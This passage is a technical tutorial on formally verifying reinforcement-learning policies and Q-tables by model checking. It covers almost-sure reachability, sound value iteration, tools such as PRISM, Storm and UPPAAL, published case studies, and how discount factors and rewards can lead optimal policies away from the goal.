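The equations have a unique solution only if we set the probability to 0 for every state that cannot reach the goal. With the faulty table from the previous example, the equation for s0 is x = x, because the only successor of s0 is s0. Every number solves this equation, including 1, although the agent has no chance of reaching the goal from s0. We therefore have to search the transition graph for such states before solving the equations.

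A failed probability check also needs a different kind of counterexample, a set of runs instead of a single run. In the damaged corridor, P≥0.9 [F goal] is false, but no single run proves this, since any run that falls into the hole could belong to an agent that succeeds 99% of the time. From s1, the agent falls at the first attempt with probability 0.1, and it stays once and then falls with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Together, these runs have probability 0.12, more than the 0.1 the property permits.

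### Probability 1 and runs that never arrive

If we repair the hole and add its probability to that of staying in place, the agent in s1 advances with probability 0.7 and stays with probability 0.3. The equation becomes x = 0.3x + 0.7, so x = 1. The agent therefore reaches the goal almost surely (with probability 1).

AF goal is nevertheless false, because the model contains the run s0 → s1 → s1 → s1 → …, in which every attempt to leave s1 fails. The chance of n failures in a row is 0.3ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so this run has probability 0. But AF goal requires every run that the transitions allow to reach the goal, regardless of its probability. Katoen uses a chain of the same shape to show that AF goal implies P≥1 [F goal] but not the other way round.

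AF is therefore usually too strict for a learned policy in a random environment. Whenever a move has some chance of leaving the agent where it was, a non-probabilistic checker can report a run in which the agent never leaves that state. This counterexample looks just like the one for the faulty table, with a single state repeating forever, even though the agent in s1 leaves with probability 0.7 at every step and the agent with the faulty table can never leave.

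AG EF distinguishes the two cases. At the faulty s0, no continuation leads to the goal, so AG EF goal is false. In the repaired corridor it is true, since the agent can still reach the goal from s1 no matter how often it has failed to advance. Katoen states that, in a finite Markov chain whose goal is absorbing (the agent never leaves it), AG EF goal is equivalent to reaching the goal with probability 1.

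To see why, suppose first that the agent can reach a state from which the goal is unreachable. Some finite path leads to that state with positive probability, and the agent cannot reach the goal afterward. The probability of reaching the goal is therefore less than 1.

Now suppose the goal is reachable from every state the agent can reach. In a chain with n states, a shortest path to the goal takes fewer than n steps. If η is the smallest positive transition probability, the agent reaches the goal within the next n steps with probability at least ηⁿ, wherever it is. The probability that it misses the goal for m consecutive blocks of n steps is at most (1 − ηⁿ)ᵐ, which tends to 0 as m grows. Haddad and Monmege (2016) use a bound of this form in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* to work out how fast their numerical method converges.

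Both conditions in the theorem matter. An infinite chain may have no smallest positive probability and no limit on the distance to the goal. Katoen's example is a random walk on an infinite line of states, where p is the probability of stepping away from the starting point. The walk returns to its starting point with probability 1 if p is at most one half, and with a lower probability otherwise. The transition graph is the same for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so no CTL formula can distinguish the two cases.

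The goal must be absorbing because AG also applies to states after the agent reaches the goal. If the agent could leave the goal and fall into a hole, AG EF goal would be false even if the agent always visited the goal first. The alternative to making the goal absorbing in the model is to use a formula that applies only until the agent arrives. For finite chains, Katoen gives A((EF goal) W goal), where W (weak until) means that EF goal must hold until the run reaches the goal, or forever if it never does.

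Two backward searches are enough to find all the states that reach the goal almost surely. In the damaged corridor with the hole, they work like this:

1. Starting from the goal, follow the transitions backwards and collect every state that can reach it. This gives the goal, s2, s1 and s0, and leaves out the hole.
2. Starting from the states left out, follow the transitions backwards again. The hole has s1 as a predecessor, and s1 has s0, so both can end up in a state from which the goal is unreachable.
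3. The states that the second search did not collect, here s2 and the goal, have probability 1.

These searches take time proportional to the number of states and transitions. They also supply the division of states that the linear equations need.

Both searches use only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. Replacing 0.7 with 0.01 in the repaired corridor would make the agent much slower, but it would still reach the goal with probability 1. This helps when the engineer has estimated the probabilities from data, because an almost-sure verdict is still correct if the estimates are off, provided no transition is missing from the model.

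The table compares the verdicts for the four corridors, all starting from s0.

| Property | Optimal table | Faulty row in s0 | Hole beside s1 | Hole repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF goal | true | false | true | true |
| AF goal | true | false | false | false |
| AG EF goal | true | false | false | true |
| Probability of reaching the goal | 1 | 0 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Probability within 3 steps | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

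AG EF can replace a probability only when all the branching in the model is random. If two actions tie in s0 and the model allows both, AG EF goal is true, even though an agent whose code always picks left never leaves s0. In an otherwise deterministic environment, AF is the right check for such a tie because it covers every way of breaking the tie. When a model contains both ties and random outcomes, AF can be too strict and AG EF too lenient, so the designer needs the minimum probability of reaching the goal over all tie-breaking choices.

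### Symbolic and bounded model checking

The algorithms so far store every state separately. Symbolic model checking uses efficient data structures to build and manipulate a compact representation of the model, as Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues describe in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*. A common choice is the binary decision diagram, a graph that represents a set of states as a condition on the bits of their variables. For example, the left half of a 1,024 × 1,024 grid contains over half a million cells, but a single bit of the horizontal coordinate determines whether a cell belongs to it.

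The checker then works with whole sets of states. To decide EF goal, it starts with the set containing only the goal and repeatedly adds every state that has at least one successor in the set. For AF goal, it adds a state only if all its successors are in the set. In the repaired corridor, both computations first add s2. The EF computation then adds s1 and s0, while the AF computation stops because s1 is one of its own successors and isn't in the set yet. The memory saved depends on how regular the sets are. The greedy actions in a learned table can follow no simple pattern, especially in states the agent rarely visited, and the diagrams may then be large.

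Bounded model checking looks for a counterexample of limited length. The checker writes a logical formula describing a run that starts in an allowed state, follows the transition relation for k steps, avoids the goal and ends in a state it visited before. It then passes the formula to a solver, which either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. For the faulty corridor table, k = 1 is enough because the run from s0 returns to s0 after one step.

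If the solver finds nothing, there is no such loop of length up to k, but there could be a longer one. Once k is at least the number of states, finding nothing proves AF goal, because a run that never reaches the goal must repeat a state by then. For properties with their own step limit, the check is complete when k reaches that limit. *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers* (Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from CartPole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The property is that the pole's angle never exceeds 10° within 100 steps from any initial state. The paper distils the learned controller into a simpler structure, such as a decision tree, so that a bounded model checker can verify it.

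### Why a computed probability needs two bounds

We can solve the linear equations exactly using fractions, as we did for the corridor. For large models, most tools use value iteration instead. It starts with a value of 0 for every undecided state and repeatedly replaces x with Ax + b. In the corridor with the hole, the value for s1 goes from 0 to 0.7, 0.84, 0.868 and 0.8736, approaching 0.875 from below.

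Value iteration is commonly stopped when the values change by less than a tolerance ε from one round to the next. But values that are far from correct can also change this little if the agent rarely leaves a state. Suppose that in s1 the agent now advances with probability 0.0007, falls with probability 0.0001 and otherwise stays. The correct answer is still 0.875, because advancing is still seven times as likely as falling. With ε = 0.001, value iteration stops after the first round, because the value has changed by only 0.0007, and it returns 0.0007. With ε = 10⁻⁶, it returns about 0.8738, which is off by more than a thousand times the tolerance.

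Established tools have made errors of this kind. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a small example at a precision of 10⁻⁶. The correct answer was 0.75, but both returned 0.7248. *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, by Baier, Klein and colleagues, reports a 41-state model with a correct answer of 0.5, for which PRISM returned about 0.1943 and another checker, MRMC, returned 0.

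Apart from rounding errors, these results are all too low, because value iteration started from 0 never exceeds the true value. A low estimate can still prove that the agent reaches the goal with at least a given probability. If the tool returns 0.7248, the property P≥0.7 [F goal] is true, but that result can't prove that P≥0.75 [F goal] is false. The problem is more serious for hazards, because underestimating the probability of falling into a hole makes the agent look safer than it is.

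Haddad and Monmege's solution, interval iteration, adds a second computation that starts the undecided states at 1 instead of 0 and applies the same update. The true value always lies between the two results. The bounds for s1 in the original damaged corridor are as follows.

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
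| 3 | 0.868 | 0.876 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.8736 | 0.8752 | 0.0016 |

After four rounds, the midpoint is within 0.0008 of the true value, at 0.8744. In the slow version, the gap between the bounds is still 0.9992 after the first round, so the computation can't stop too early. As with the linear equations, the computation must first set the states that cannot reach the goal to 0. Otherwise the bounds for the faulty s0 would stay at 0 and 1.

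Interval iteration can take many rounds. Quatmann and Katoen found that it needed roughly 300,000 on the example for which PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248. Their method obtains tighter bounds by also tracking the probability that the agent is still undecided after k steps. From the damaged s1, the agent has advanced with probability 0.7 after one step and is still undecided with probability 0.2. If it is undecided, it must still be in s1, so its chances of eventually advancing or falling are in the same ratio as before. The method therefore gets the exact answer, 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, after one step. On a large set of benchmarks, it was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration.

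Another option is to guess an upper bound and then prove it, as Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) do in *Optimistic Value Iteration*. If an update doesn't raise any of the guessed values, they are all upper bounds. For s1, a guess of 0.876 becomes 0.2 × 0.876 + 0.7 = 0.8752, which is lower, so 0.876 is an upper bound.

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that variants of value iteration are still the default in PRISM and Storm, although later work added the two-sided stopping rule to model checkers. Anyone who reports a probability for a learned table should therefore check which stopping rule the tool applied. The backward searches are better for deciding whether the probability is exactly 1, because a lower bound of 0.999999 is compatible with both certain success and a one-in-a-billion chance of falling into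 a hole.

Even a sound algorithm can give a wrong answer if its implementation has a bug or floating-point rounding pushes a bound past the true value. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having Storm output a certificate, a set of numbers that a much simpler program can check. For upper bounds, the program only has to check that one update raises none of them, as in the test above. For lower bounds, one update must not reduce any value, and the certificate also includes each state's distance to the goal.

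The distances rule out false certificates for loops. In the faulty s0, a claimed lower bound of 1 passes the update test because the update leaves it unchanged. But a state's distance must be at least one more than that of its nearest successor, and s0's only successor is itself. No finite number satisfies this, so the checker rejects the bound. Chatterjee and colleagues proved their method sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and generated a formally verified checker from it.

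## Model checkers and published verifications of learned tables

Anyone verifying a learned table can use an existing model checker instead of programming these algorithms. Each tool accepts only certain kinds of model, which limits the goal properties it can decide.

| Tool | Model | Typical goal query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuSMV, nuXmv | Finite system with nondeterministic choices | AF goal, AG EF goal | True, or a counterexample |
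| SPIN | Finite-state processes running side by side | F goal | No error, or a counterexample |
| PRISM, Storm | Markov chain or MDP | P=? [F goal], Pmax=? [F goal] | A probability |
| UPPAAL STRATEGO | Timed game, with or without a strategy | A<> goal under a strategy | Satisfied or not |

"Nondeterministic" refers to choices without probabilities, like the tied actions modelled earlier. NuSMV reads SMV files like the one for the corridor and accepts both CTL and LTL. Its successor, nuXmv, also handles variables with infinitely many values, such as unbounded integers, but a table with finitely many rows rarely needs them.

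SPIN's input language, Promela, describes processes that run concurrently and exchange messages, which suits models with several agents. SPIN builds states as it searches, so it can find a counterexample before it has built the whole model. It accepts only LTL, so it can check F goal but not AG EF goal.

PRISM and Storm can compute the probability that a policy reaches its goal, which can then be compared with any threshold. In an example from *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a policy reaches its goal with probability 0.82, so it satisfies a lower bound of 0.8 but violates one of 0.9. The same paper gives the formula P≥0.99 [¬collision U goal], where U means "until". It requires a probability of at least 0.99 that the agent reaches the goal without colliding on the way. Using F goal ("eventually goal") instead would also count runs that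 collide before reaching the goal, if the model lets the agent continue after a collision.

Both tools can also analyse an MDP before anyone has trained a policy. The query Pmax=? [F goal] computes the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy can achieve, and Storm also returns a policy that achieves it, as Volk and colleagues explain. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses the checker to compute, for every action in every state, the probability of success if the agent takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. These probabilities are the exact Q-values for an undiscounted reward of 1 at the goal. They do not replace the returned policy, because they don't always show which action to take. In the corridor, all six values are 1, since an agent that moves left can still turn round later.

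UPPAAL is a model checker for real-time systems. It models them as timed automata, which are finite graphs with clocks that transitions can test and reset. In a timed game, the agent controls some of the transitions and the environment controls the rest. UPPAAL STRATEGO combines the model checker with simulation, learning and the exhaustive game solver UPPAAL TIGA. Its query `A<> goal` is equivalent to `AF goal` from the previous section, and adding `under opt` restricts the agent to the strategy named `opt`.

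### A grid with a moving adversary

In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) trained a Q-learning agent to cross a 6 × 6 grid from one corner to the opposite corner while an adversary tried to collide with it. The agent received −1 per step, 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for a collision. An episode ended at the goal, at a collision or after 100 steps.

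Two of the adversaries patrolled fixed routes near the goal, and a third used Q-learning, with a reward of 100 for each collision. After 2,000 episodes, an agent that couldn't see its surroundings had a collision rate of 86% against the learning adversary, compared with 40% and 20% against the patrols. Letting the agent observe neighbouring cells cut these rates to about 40%, 7% and 0%.

The team then tried three defences against the learning adversary. Two shaped the reward, one using the distance to the goal and the other using the estimated probability of avoiding a collision at the current location. The third made the agent take its second-best action whenever the best one would lead into the adversary. After training, the team extracted a Markov chain for each case and checked three goal properties in PRISM.

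| Defence | Collision rate | P≥1 [G F goal] | Goal within 100 steps | Goal eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | false | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping by distance | 0.05 | true | 0.1 | 1 |
| Shaping by collision probability | 0.30 | false | 0 | 0 |
| Second-best action | 0.00 | false | 0 | 0 |

The agent that falls back on its second-best action has the lowest collision rate but never reaches the goal, because it keeps dodging the adversary until time runs out. A designer who looked only at collisions would have picked this agent, which is a good reason to check reachability separately.

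With shaping by distance, the agent eventually reaches the goal with probability 1 but has a 10% chance of reaching it within 100 steps. The 10% figure is the relevant one because episodes stop after 100 steps. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues conclude that none of the four scenarios is safe.

But the 10% is hard to reconcile with the training record. Over 2,000 episodes, this agent collected about 45,240 in total reward, or about 23 per episode. It can earn at most 91 in a successful episode, because the shortest route takes ten steps, and at most −100 in a failed one. To average 23, it must have reached the goal in at least 64% of episodes, unless the reported rewards include the shaping bonus.

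The way the team extracted the chain may explain the discrepancy. They built it from the 100 episodes that followed training and used the Q-values to compute action probabilities. Its states are the agent's 36 possible locations and don't include the adversary's position, even though the agent's choices depend on it.

Leaving part of the state out of a chain can greatly overstate the probability of reaching the goal. Suppose that in half of all episodes a guard stands in a doorway and never moves. The agent waits if it sees the guard and otherwise walks through, so it reaches the goal half the time. In a chain that includes only the agent's location, the agent in front of the door sometimes waits and sometimes walks through. Each step is a new random draw, so the agent eventually gets through with probability 1.

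The 36 locations also don't include a state for "the agent has collided", and none of the three formulas mentions collisions. Verifying safe arrival would require adding such a state and checking the until formula above. The chain also omits any event that didn't occur in the 100 episodes, like the trapdoor in the earlier example.

A probability of exactly 0 in the table means that the chain contains no path from the start to the goal. On an open grid, an agent that gives every action some probability has some chance of reaching the goal, so the chain must leave out some of the moves that an exploring agent can make. We can therefore infer little from the zeros about an agent that keeps exploring, and nothing about how the agent would fare once the adversary had learned more.

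A more faithful model would still be small enough for PRISM to check easily. With both players' tables frozen, the positions of agent and adversary form at most 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs. The script would look up both players' actions for each pair and could send every collision to a separate terminal state.

### Learned schedules for an autonomous quarry

*Verifiable Strategy Synthesis for Multiple Autonomous Agents*, by Gu, Jensen and colleagues, separates the learned table from the model of the environment more clearly. Its case study, from Volvo Construction Equipment, is a quarry where autonomous vehicles carry stones from piles to crushers. Under a valid plan, each vehicle goes to the right places, tasks are done in the required order, and everything is finished before a deadline. The vehicles choose where to go and what to do, but the environment determines how long each task takes, between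 a best-case and a worst-case time.

The MCRL method learns a plan by Q-learning and then verifies it. A row of the Q-table records how many rounds of tasks each vehicle has completed, the current task and location, and which tasks are finished. An action is either a move to a location or the start of a task. The table contains no clock values, because simulation cannot sample all the values of a continuous variable. The plan depends on the task status of every vehicle, so the vehicles have to communicate to follow it.

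MCRL uses different models for learning and verification. Simulation has to draw a duration for each task, so the learning model is a stochastic timed game, with durations distributed uniformly between the best and worst case. The verification model is the same game without probabilities, because the vehicles must finish on time for every permitted combination of durations, however unlikely.

For example, suppose a plan fails only when two trucks arrive at a crusher at exactly the same time. With continuous random durations, this can have probability 0, and the simulator may never produce it. The game without probabilities includes this case, so the exhaustive check finds the fault. The verdict also holds if the uniform distribution is unrealistic, because the check doesn't use the distribution. A poor choice of distribution does make it harder to learn a good plan.

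During verification, UPPAAL STRATEGO checks the table whenever the vehicles have several actions available and follows only the action with the highest value. If several actions tie, it explores all of them, so the result holds for any tie-breaking rule. If the plan fails verification, the user can learn a new one from more simulations.

Gu and colleagues compared MCRL with UPPAAL TIGA, which searches the game exhaustively for a plan instead of learning one. They ran MCRL with STRATEGO's internal Q-learning and with an external library, on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

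| Vehicles | Tasks | TIGA | MCRL, internal | MCRL, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.22 s | 0.57 s | 2.0 s |
| 4 | 3 | 18.1 s | 2.2 s | 7.3 s |
| 5 | 3 | 53.8 min | 38.2 s | 53.0 s |
| 6 | 3 | out of memory | 7.9 min | 14.8 min |
| 2 | 5 | 0.06 s | 0.35 s | 1.1 s |
| 2 | 8 | 1 s | 3.4 min | 8.2 min |
| 2 | 10 | 3.9 s | 33.7 min | 46.4 min |

Learning helps when there are many vehicles. With five, internal Q-learning is over 80 times faster than exhaustive search, and with six, it finds a plan while TIGA runs out of memory. The reported plans for four, five and six vehicles passed verification. Fixing the vehicles' choices removes most of the branching that TIGA has to explore, leaving mainly the environment's choices.

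With many tasks, the result is reversed. For two vehicles and ten tasks, TIGA takes under 4 seconds, while MCRL takes over half an hour and produces a complete plan in fewer than 10% of attempts. Gu and colleagues explain that MCRL learns only from simulations that finish all the tasks in time. When there are many tasks, random behaviour almost never produces such a simulation, so the agent has little to learn from. They expect penalising failed runs to help considerably but leave this for future work.

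The same problem already appears as the number of vehicles grows. With four vehicles, MCRL needed 2,000 simulations to collect 100 successful ones. With six, the external version needed 100,000 simulations to collect 200, and the internal version needed 150,000.

In MCRL, a passed check is a proof, but a failed one rules out only the table that was checked, so a plan may still exist. TIGA is complete, which means that it finds a plan whenever there is one, given enough time and memory.

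The wording of the timing query also matters. One version in the paper requires that every run eventually reaches a state where all tasks are finished *and* the time is within the limit. Another replaces "and" with "implies". As printed, that version is true in the first state because no task is finished yet, so a plan that never does any work would pass. The "and" version doesn't have this problem, so it is the one to copy.

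### Storm on policies that are not tables

Gross and Spieker's benchmarks are often relevant to tabular policies, but their three policies are all neural networks trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly instead of learning Q-values. Their verification method would also work for a table, since it only queries the policy in each state.

In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall, and in Avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid. Gross and Spieker compared their model of the full stochastic policy with two baselines. The first keeps only the policy's most likely action in each state, and the second checks the whole MDP without the policy.

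| Query | Most likely action | Full stochastic policy | Whole MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| States and time | 123, 2.5 s | 496, 11 s | 496, 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber: collide | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| States and time | 8,192, 146 s | 40,960, 1,313 s | 40,960, 0.4 s |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| States and time | 625, 1.5 s | 15,625, 1,325 s | 15,625, 2.0 s |

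Keeping only the most likely action is much faster, and it gives the right answer in Freeway and Avoidance. But in Crazy Climber, sampling the actions raises the probability of a collision from 0 to 1, and the baseline's output does not reveal this. For a greedy table, keeping only the best action gives the exact model.

The whole-MDP results are bounds over all policies and don't describe the trained one, but they can help locate a problem. In Freeway, some policy reaches the other side with probability 1, while the trained policy does so with probability 0.7, so the 30% failure rate comes from the policy rather than the task. In Crazy Climber and Avoidance, the worst-case crash probability of 1.0 shows only that a sufficiently bad policy would crash.

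Checking the whole MDP is also the fastest method in Freeway and Crazy Climber, although its model has the most transitions. Gross and Spieker report that Storm's checking time is negligible, so nearly all of the 1,313 seconds for the Crazy Climber policy went into building the Markov chain, which requires querying the policy in each of 40,960 states.

*Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* shows more clearly how much time these queries take. In Freeway, a simulated quantum circuit and a classical policy produced chains of the same size, with 496 states and 2,080 transitions. Verification took 84 seconds for the quantum policy and 4 seconds for the classical one. On Frozen Lake, with 17 states, it took 6 seconds for the quantum policy and 0.2 seconds for the classical one. The paper attributes the difference mainly to evaluating the circuit in every state.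 A Q-table is at the fast end of this range because a query only reads one row.

### A 6 × 6 table for a mobile robot

*Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Probability Models* (Arumugam and Alagumalai, 2025) applies Q-learning and PRISM to a robot that moves between six rooms, with room 5 as the goal. The Q-table has one row for each room and one column for each possible next room. The robot picks the highest-valued entry, and it has a given probability of getting through each room. This setting is close to ideal for tabular verification, but the published model has basic errors.

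In a Markov chain, the probabilities of leaving a state must sum to 1. In the printed PRISM code, room 0 leads to room 3 with probability 0.92 and to room 5 with probability 0.866, which sum to 1.786. For room 4, the probabilities sum to more than 3.6. PRISM would reject such a model, so the published code can't have produced the results. Arumugam and Alagumalai also describe a value of 0.98 as the chance that the robot fails, although they present the method as a success. Their list of training parameters includes a replay buffer and the Adam optimiser, which belong to deep Q-learning, not to a 6 × 6 table.

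A corrected model would need a failure state for the remaining probability. For instance, the robot can go from room 0 to room 4 and then to the goal, room 5. With the stated probability of 0.8936 for passing room 4 and the code's 0.866 for entering room 5, this route succeeds with probability 0.8936 × 0.866 ≈ 0.77. The remaining 0.23 would go to the failure state. Without this correction, the paper's reliability figures are not evidence about the learned table.

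### Learning the reachability values directly

Chang and Bansal (2026) learn tables for reachability directly, instead of verifying tables that an agent learned from discounted rewards. Their Q-learning algorithm, Quasar, needs memory for only one table, and its estimates converge to the true reachability values. On a model of three dining philosophers (a standard problem about processes that share resources), with 956 states and 3,342 state-action pairs, the better of two Quasar variants had a median error of 0 after 36 hours. A competing method, STAGED-PAC, still had an error of 0.02.

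The guarantee requires that the MDP has no end components, which are sets of states where some choice of actions can keep the agent forever. The corridor violates this condition, since an agent that always moves left stays in s0. For some of the benchmarks, Chang and Bansal first merged each end component into a single state and trained on the smaller model. Merging them requires knowing where they are, which removes some of the convenience of learning without a model.

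*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) tests another learning algorithm on nine PRISM benchmarks and compares its performance with the best achievable probability. That probability is 1 for most of the benchmarks in the paper's plots, but 0.55 for Pacman and 0.50 for a model of a network protocol. A policy that reaches the goal in half of its runs is therefore optimal for the network protocol, though it would be far from optimal on most of the other benchmarks. Anyone verifying a learned table can make the same comparison by running the Pmax query on the full MDP, if it fits in memory.

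Neither approach makes verification redundant, since both guarantees concern unlimited training.

### What limits scale in practice

The number of states grows fastest with the number of things that move independently. In the quarry, TIGA explored 775 states for two vehicles, 764,001 for four and over 33 million for five. Adding tasks had a weaker effect. With two vehicles, going from five tasks to ten raised the number from 11,746 to 586,124. The 15,625 states in Avoidance equal 25³, which fits an agent and two obstacles on a 5 × 5 grid. The grid in the *COOL-MC* benchmark is 10 × 10, so the same three bodies give 100³, or a million states, which is 64 times as many.

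Randomness in the policy adds transitions even when the environment stays the same. In Avoidance, the chain that follows only the policy's most likely actions has 8,698 transitions, while the one for the full stochastic policy has 892,165. Verifying a table therefore takes less computation if exploration is switched off before deployment.

For large models, the script that builds the chain can become a bottleneck before the checker does. The Avoidance chain took about 22 minutes to build and check, compared with 2 seconds for the whole MDP. Looking up an action in a table is fast, but a Python script that creates states one at a time still has to process every transition. Writing the policy into the PRISM file avoids this because the checker then builds the model itself, but a file with one line per state can become very long.

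Learning can also fail before verification becomes difficult, as it did for MCRL with ten tasks. At that size, exhaustive search works better, and a learned table is useful only if the designer needs one for another reason, such as adapting to a real environment that differs from the model.

When the table has a row for every state of the model, a computer that could train the table normally has enough memory to store the transition system under the greedy policy. A table with a million states and four actions contains four million numbers. In a deterministic environment, each state has only one successor under the greedy policy, so the transition system has a million entries and takes less space than the table. If every action has three possible outcomes, as on slippery ice, it has at most three million transitions.

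Verification is difficult when the model needs variables that the table lacks. The quarry table has no clocks, but the verification model must include them to check whether the vehicles meet their deadline. Similarly, a model must track the exact fuel level when the agent perceives it only roughly, and an adversary's position when the agent can see it only in neighbouring cells. Each such variable multiplies the number of states to check without adding rows to the table, so the size of a Q-table can be a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

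## Why a fully trained table can still miss the goal

A check sometimes fails because the agent needed more training, having rarely visited some of the table's rows. But a table can also be exactly right for the rewards and discount factor the designer chose and still lead the agent away from the goal. More training can't fix that problem and can even cause it.

### Ties when the discount factor is 1

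In the corridor, left is worse than right only because of discounting. Without discounting, all six exact values are 1, and an agent that breaks ties in favour of left never leaves s0.

Suppose the table starts at zero, the learning rate is 1, and the agent walks straight to the goal three times. The entries for right are now all 1 and the entries for left are all 0, so the greedy policy reaches the goal from every start. Then the agent explores by moving left in s0. The update sets the entry for left in s0 to the highest value in that row, which is 1. This makes the table more accurate, but the policy is now unreliable because the two actions tie in s0.

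Any discount factor between 0 and 1 breaks these ties in favour of the shorter route. With γ = 0.9, the value of right in s0 is 0.081 higher than the value of left. With γ = 0.99, the difference is only 0.0098, so a smaller training error can reverse the choice.

A discount factor of 0 brings the ties back, since each action is then worth only its immediate reward. In Jueng's grid, ordinary steps all have the same reward, so all actions have equal value unless the agent is next to the goal or a pit. With this setting, the greedy policy never solved the task.

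### Rewards on the way to the goal

Suppose the agent in the corridor also receives a reward of 0.1 for each step it spends waiting in s0, which it does by moving left into the wall. With γ at 0.9, waiting forever is worth

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.0

Walking to the goal is worth 0.81, less than waiting forever, so the optimal policy in s0 is to wait forever. The smallest reward that makes waiting optimal is 0.081, the difference between the values of right and left in the original table.

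A slightly larger reward affects the other starts too. At 0.13 per step, waiting in s0 is worth 1.3. From s2, which is right beside the goal, walking back to s0 takes two steps and is worth 0.81 × 1.3 = 1.053. Entering the goal is worth only 1, so an agent that starts in s2 walks back to s0.

The distraction can also end the episode. In Jueng's grid, the nearest pit is four steps from the start and the goal is eight. Each step before the last costs 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. If falling into the pit earns a reward of R, that route is worth 0.857 × R − 0.285, while the route to the goal is worth 6.38. The pit route is therefore worth more when R exceeds 7.774. When Jueng set R to 20, all ten agents learned to walk into a pit, which was the optimal policy for those rewards.

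Costs can have the same effect, because discounting makes the total finite even when the costs continue forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with positions 0 to 5, where the goal is at 5 and a step from position x costs x + 1. Without discounting, walking from 0 to the goal costs 15, while staying at 0 forever, at 1 per step, has an infinite cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk costs 11.4 and staying costs 10, so the optimal policy stays at 0. It goes to the goal only if the discount factor is above about 0.916.

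Georgiev and colleagues recommend positive costs without discounting. This works well if some policy is certain to reach the goal, because never arriving then has infinite cost. But if falling into a hole ends the episode, the agent stops accumulating costs. Suppose that each step costs 1, and that the agent can choose between a four-step route that always reaches the goal and a single step that reaches it with probability 0.8 and otherwise drops the agent into a hole. The single step has the lower expected cost, 1 compared with 4, unless the designer adds a penalty of more than 15 for falling.

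We could instead keep the discounted rewards and require the agent to reach the goal. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a problem may have no optimal policy. In the corridor with the waiting reward of 0.1, waiting n steps and then walking to the goal has a discounted return of 1 − 0.19 × 0.9ⁿ. Waiting one more step always increases this return slightly, but an agent that waits forever never reaches the goal.

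Savas and colleagues also prove that there is always a near-optimal policy that uses the same rule at every step. Here, the agent could leave s0 with probability 0.01 at each step. This policy has a value of about 0.98 and reaches the goal with probability 1. A greedy policy with a single best action in s0 can't do this, since it either waits forever or leaves at once.

### A quick risk against a slow certainty

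Discounting can make an agent take risks even when the only reward is at the goal. Suppose the same two routes have no step costs, the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The risky step is then worth 0.8, while the certain route is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 because its reward arrives three steps later than the risky route's. The optimal table therefore sends the agent along the risky route, and a model checker will correctly report that the agent misses the goal with probability 0.2.

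Raising the discount factor γ above 0.928 makes the certain route the better one, but longer routes need a larger γ. If the certain route takes 50 steps, it is worth only 0.61 at γ = 0.99, and γ has to exceed 0.995 before the agent prefers it.

A larger discount factor also makes it easier for other rewards to draw the agent away from the goal. The table compares the four-step route with the smallest waiting reward that keeps the agent in s0.

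| γ | Risky step | Certain four-step route | Smallest waiting reward that traps the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.729 | 0.081 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.857 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.970 | 0.0098 |

If the only reward is for reaching the goal, a discount factor γ close enough to 1 makes the optimal policy one with the highest possible probability of reaching it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for a finite set of policies, and also proves that, among policies that share this probability, the optimal one takes the fewest steps on successful runs. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves that, as γ approaches 1, the highest discounted value approaches the highest probability of reaching the goal.

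These results are consistent with the theorem by Alur and colleagues that no general translation into discounted reward preserves the optimal policies, because the theorem has the designer fix the rewards and the discount factor before the transition probabilities are set (*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). If the designer picks a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, the certain route is worth 0.970, so the agent will wrongly prefer a risky step that succeeds with probability 0.98. The theorem also covers reward machines, which are finite automata that can base the reward on what happened earlier in the run.

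For any environment, some discount factor γ is large enough, but how large γ must be depends on the transition probabilities. A Q-learning agent isn't given these probabilities, so its designer can't be sure in advance that the chosen γ is large enough.

### Rows that the agent rarely visited

All the failures so far occur even when the table is exact. After finite training, entries can also be wrong because the agent rarely tried the corresponding actions. This happened in Jueng's test of ten agents, discussed earlier, where the largest error in any state's value still averaged 0.34 after 50,000 episodes.

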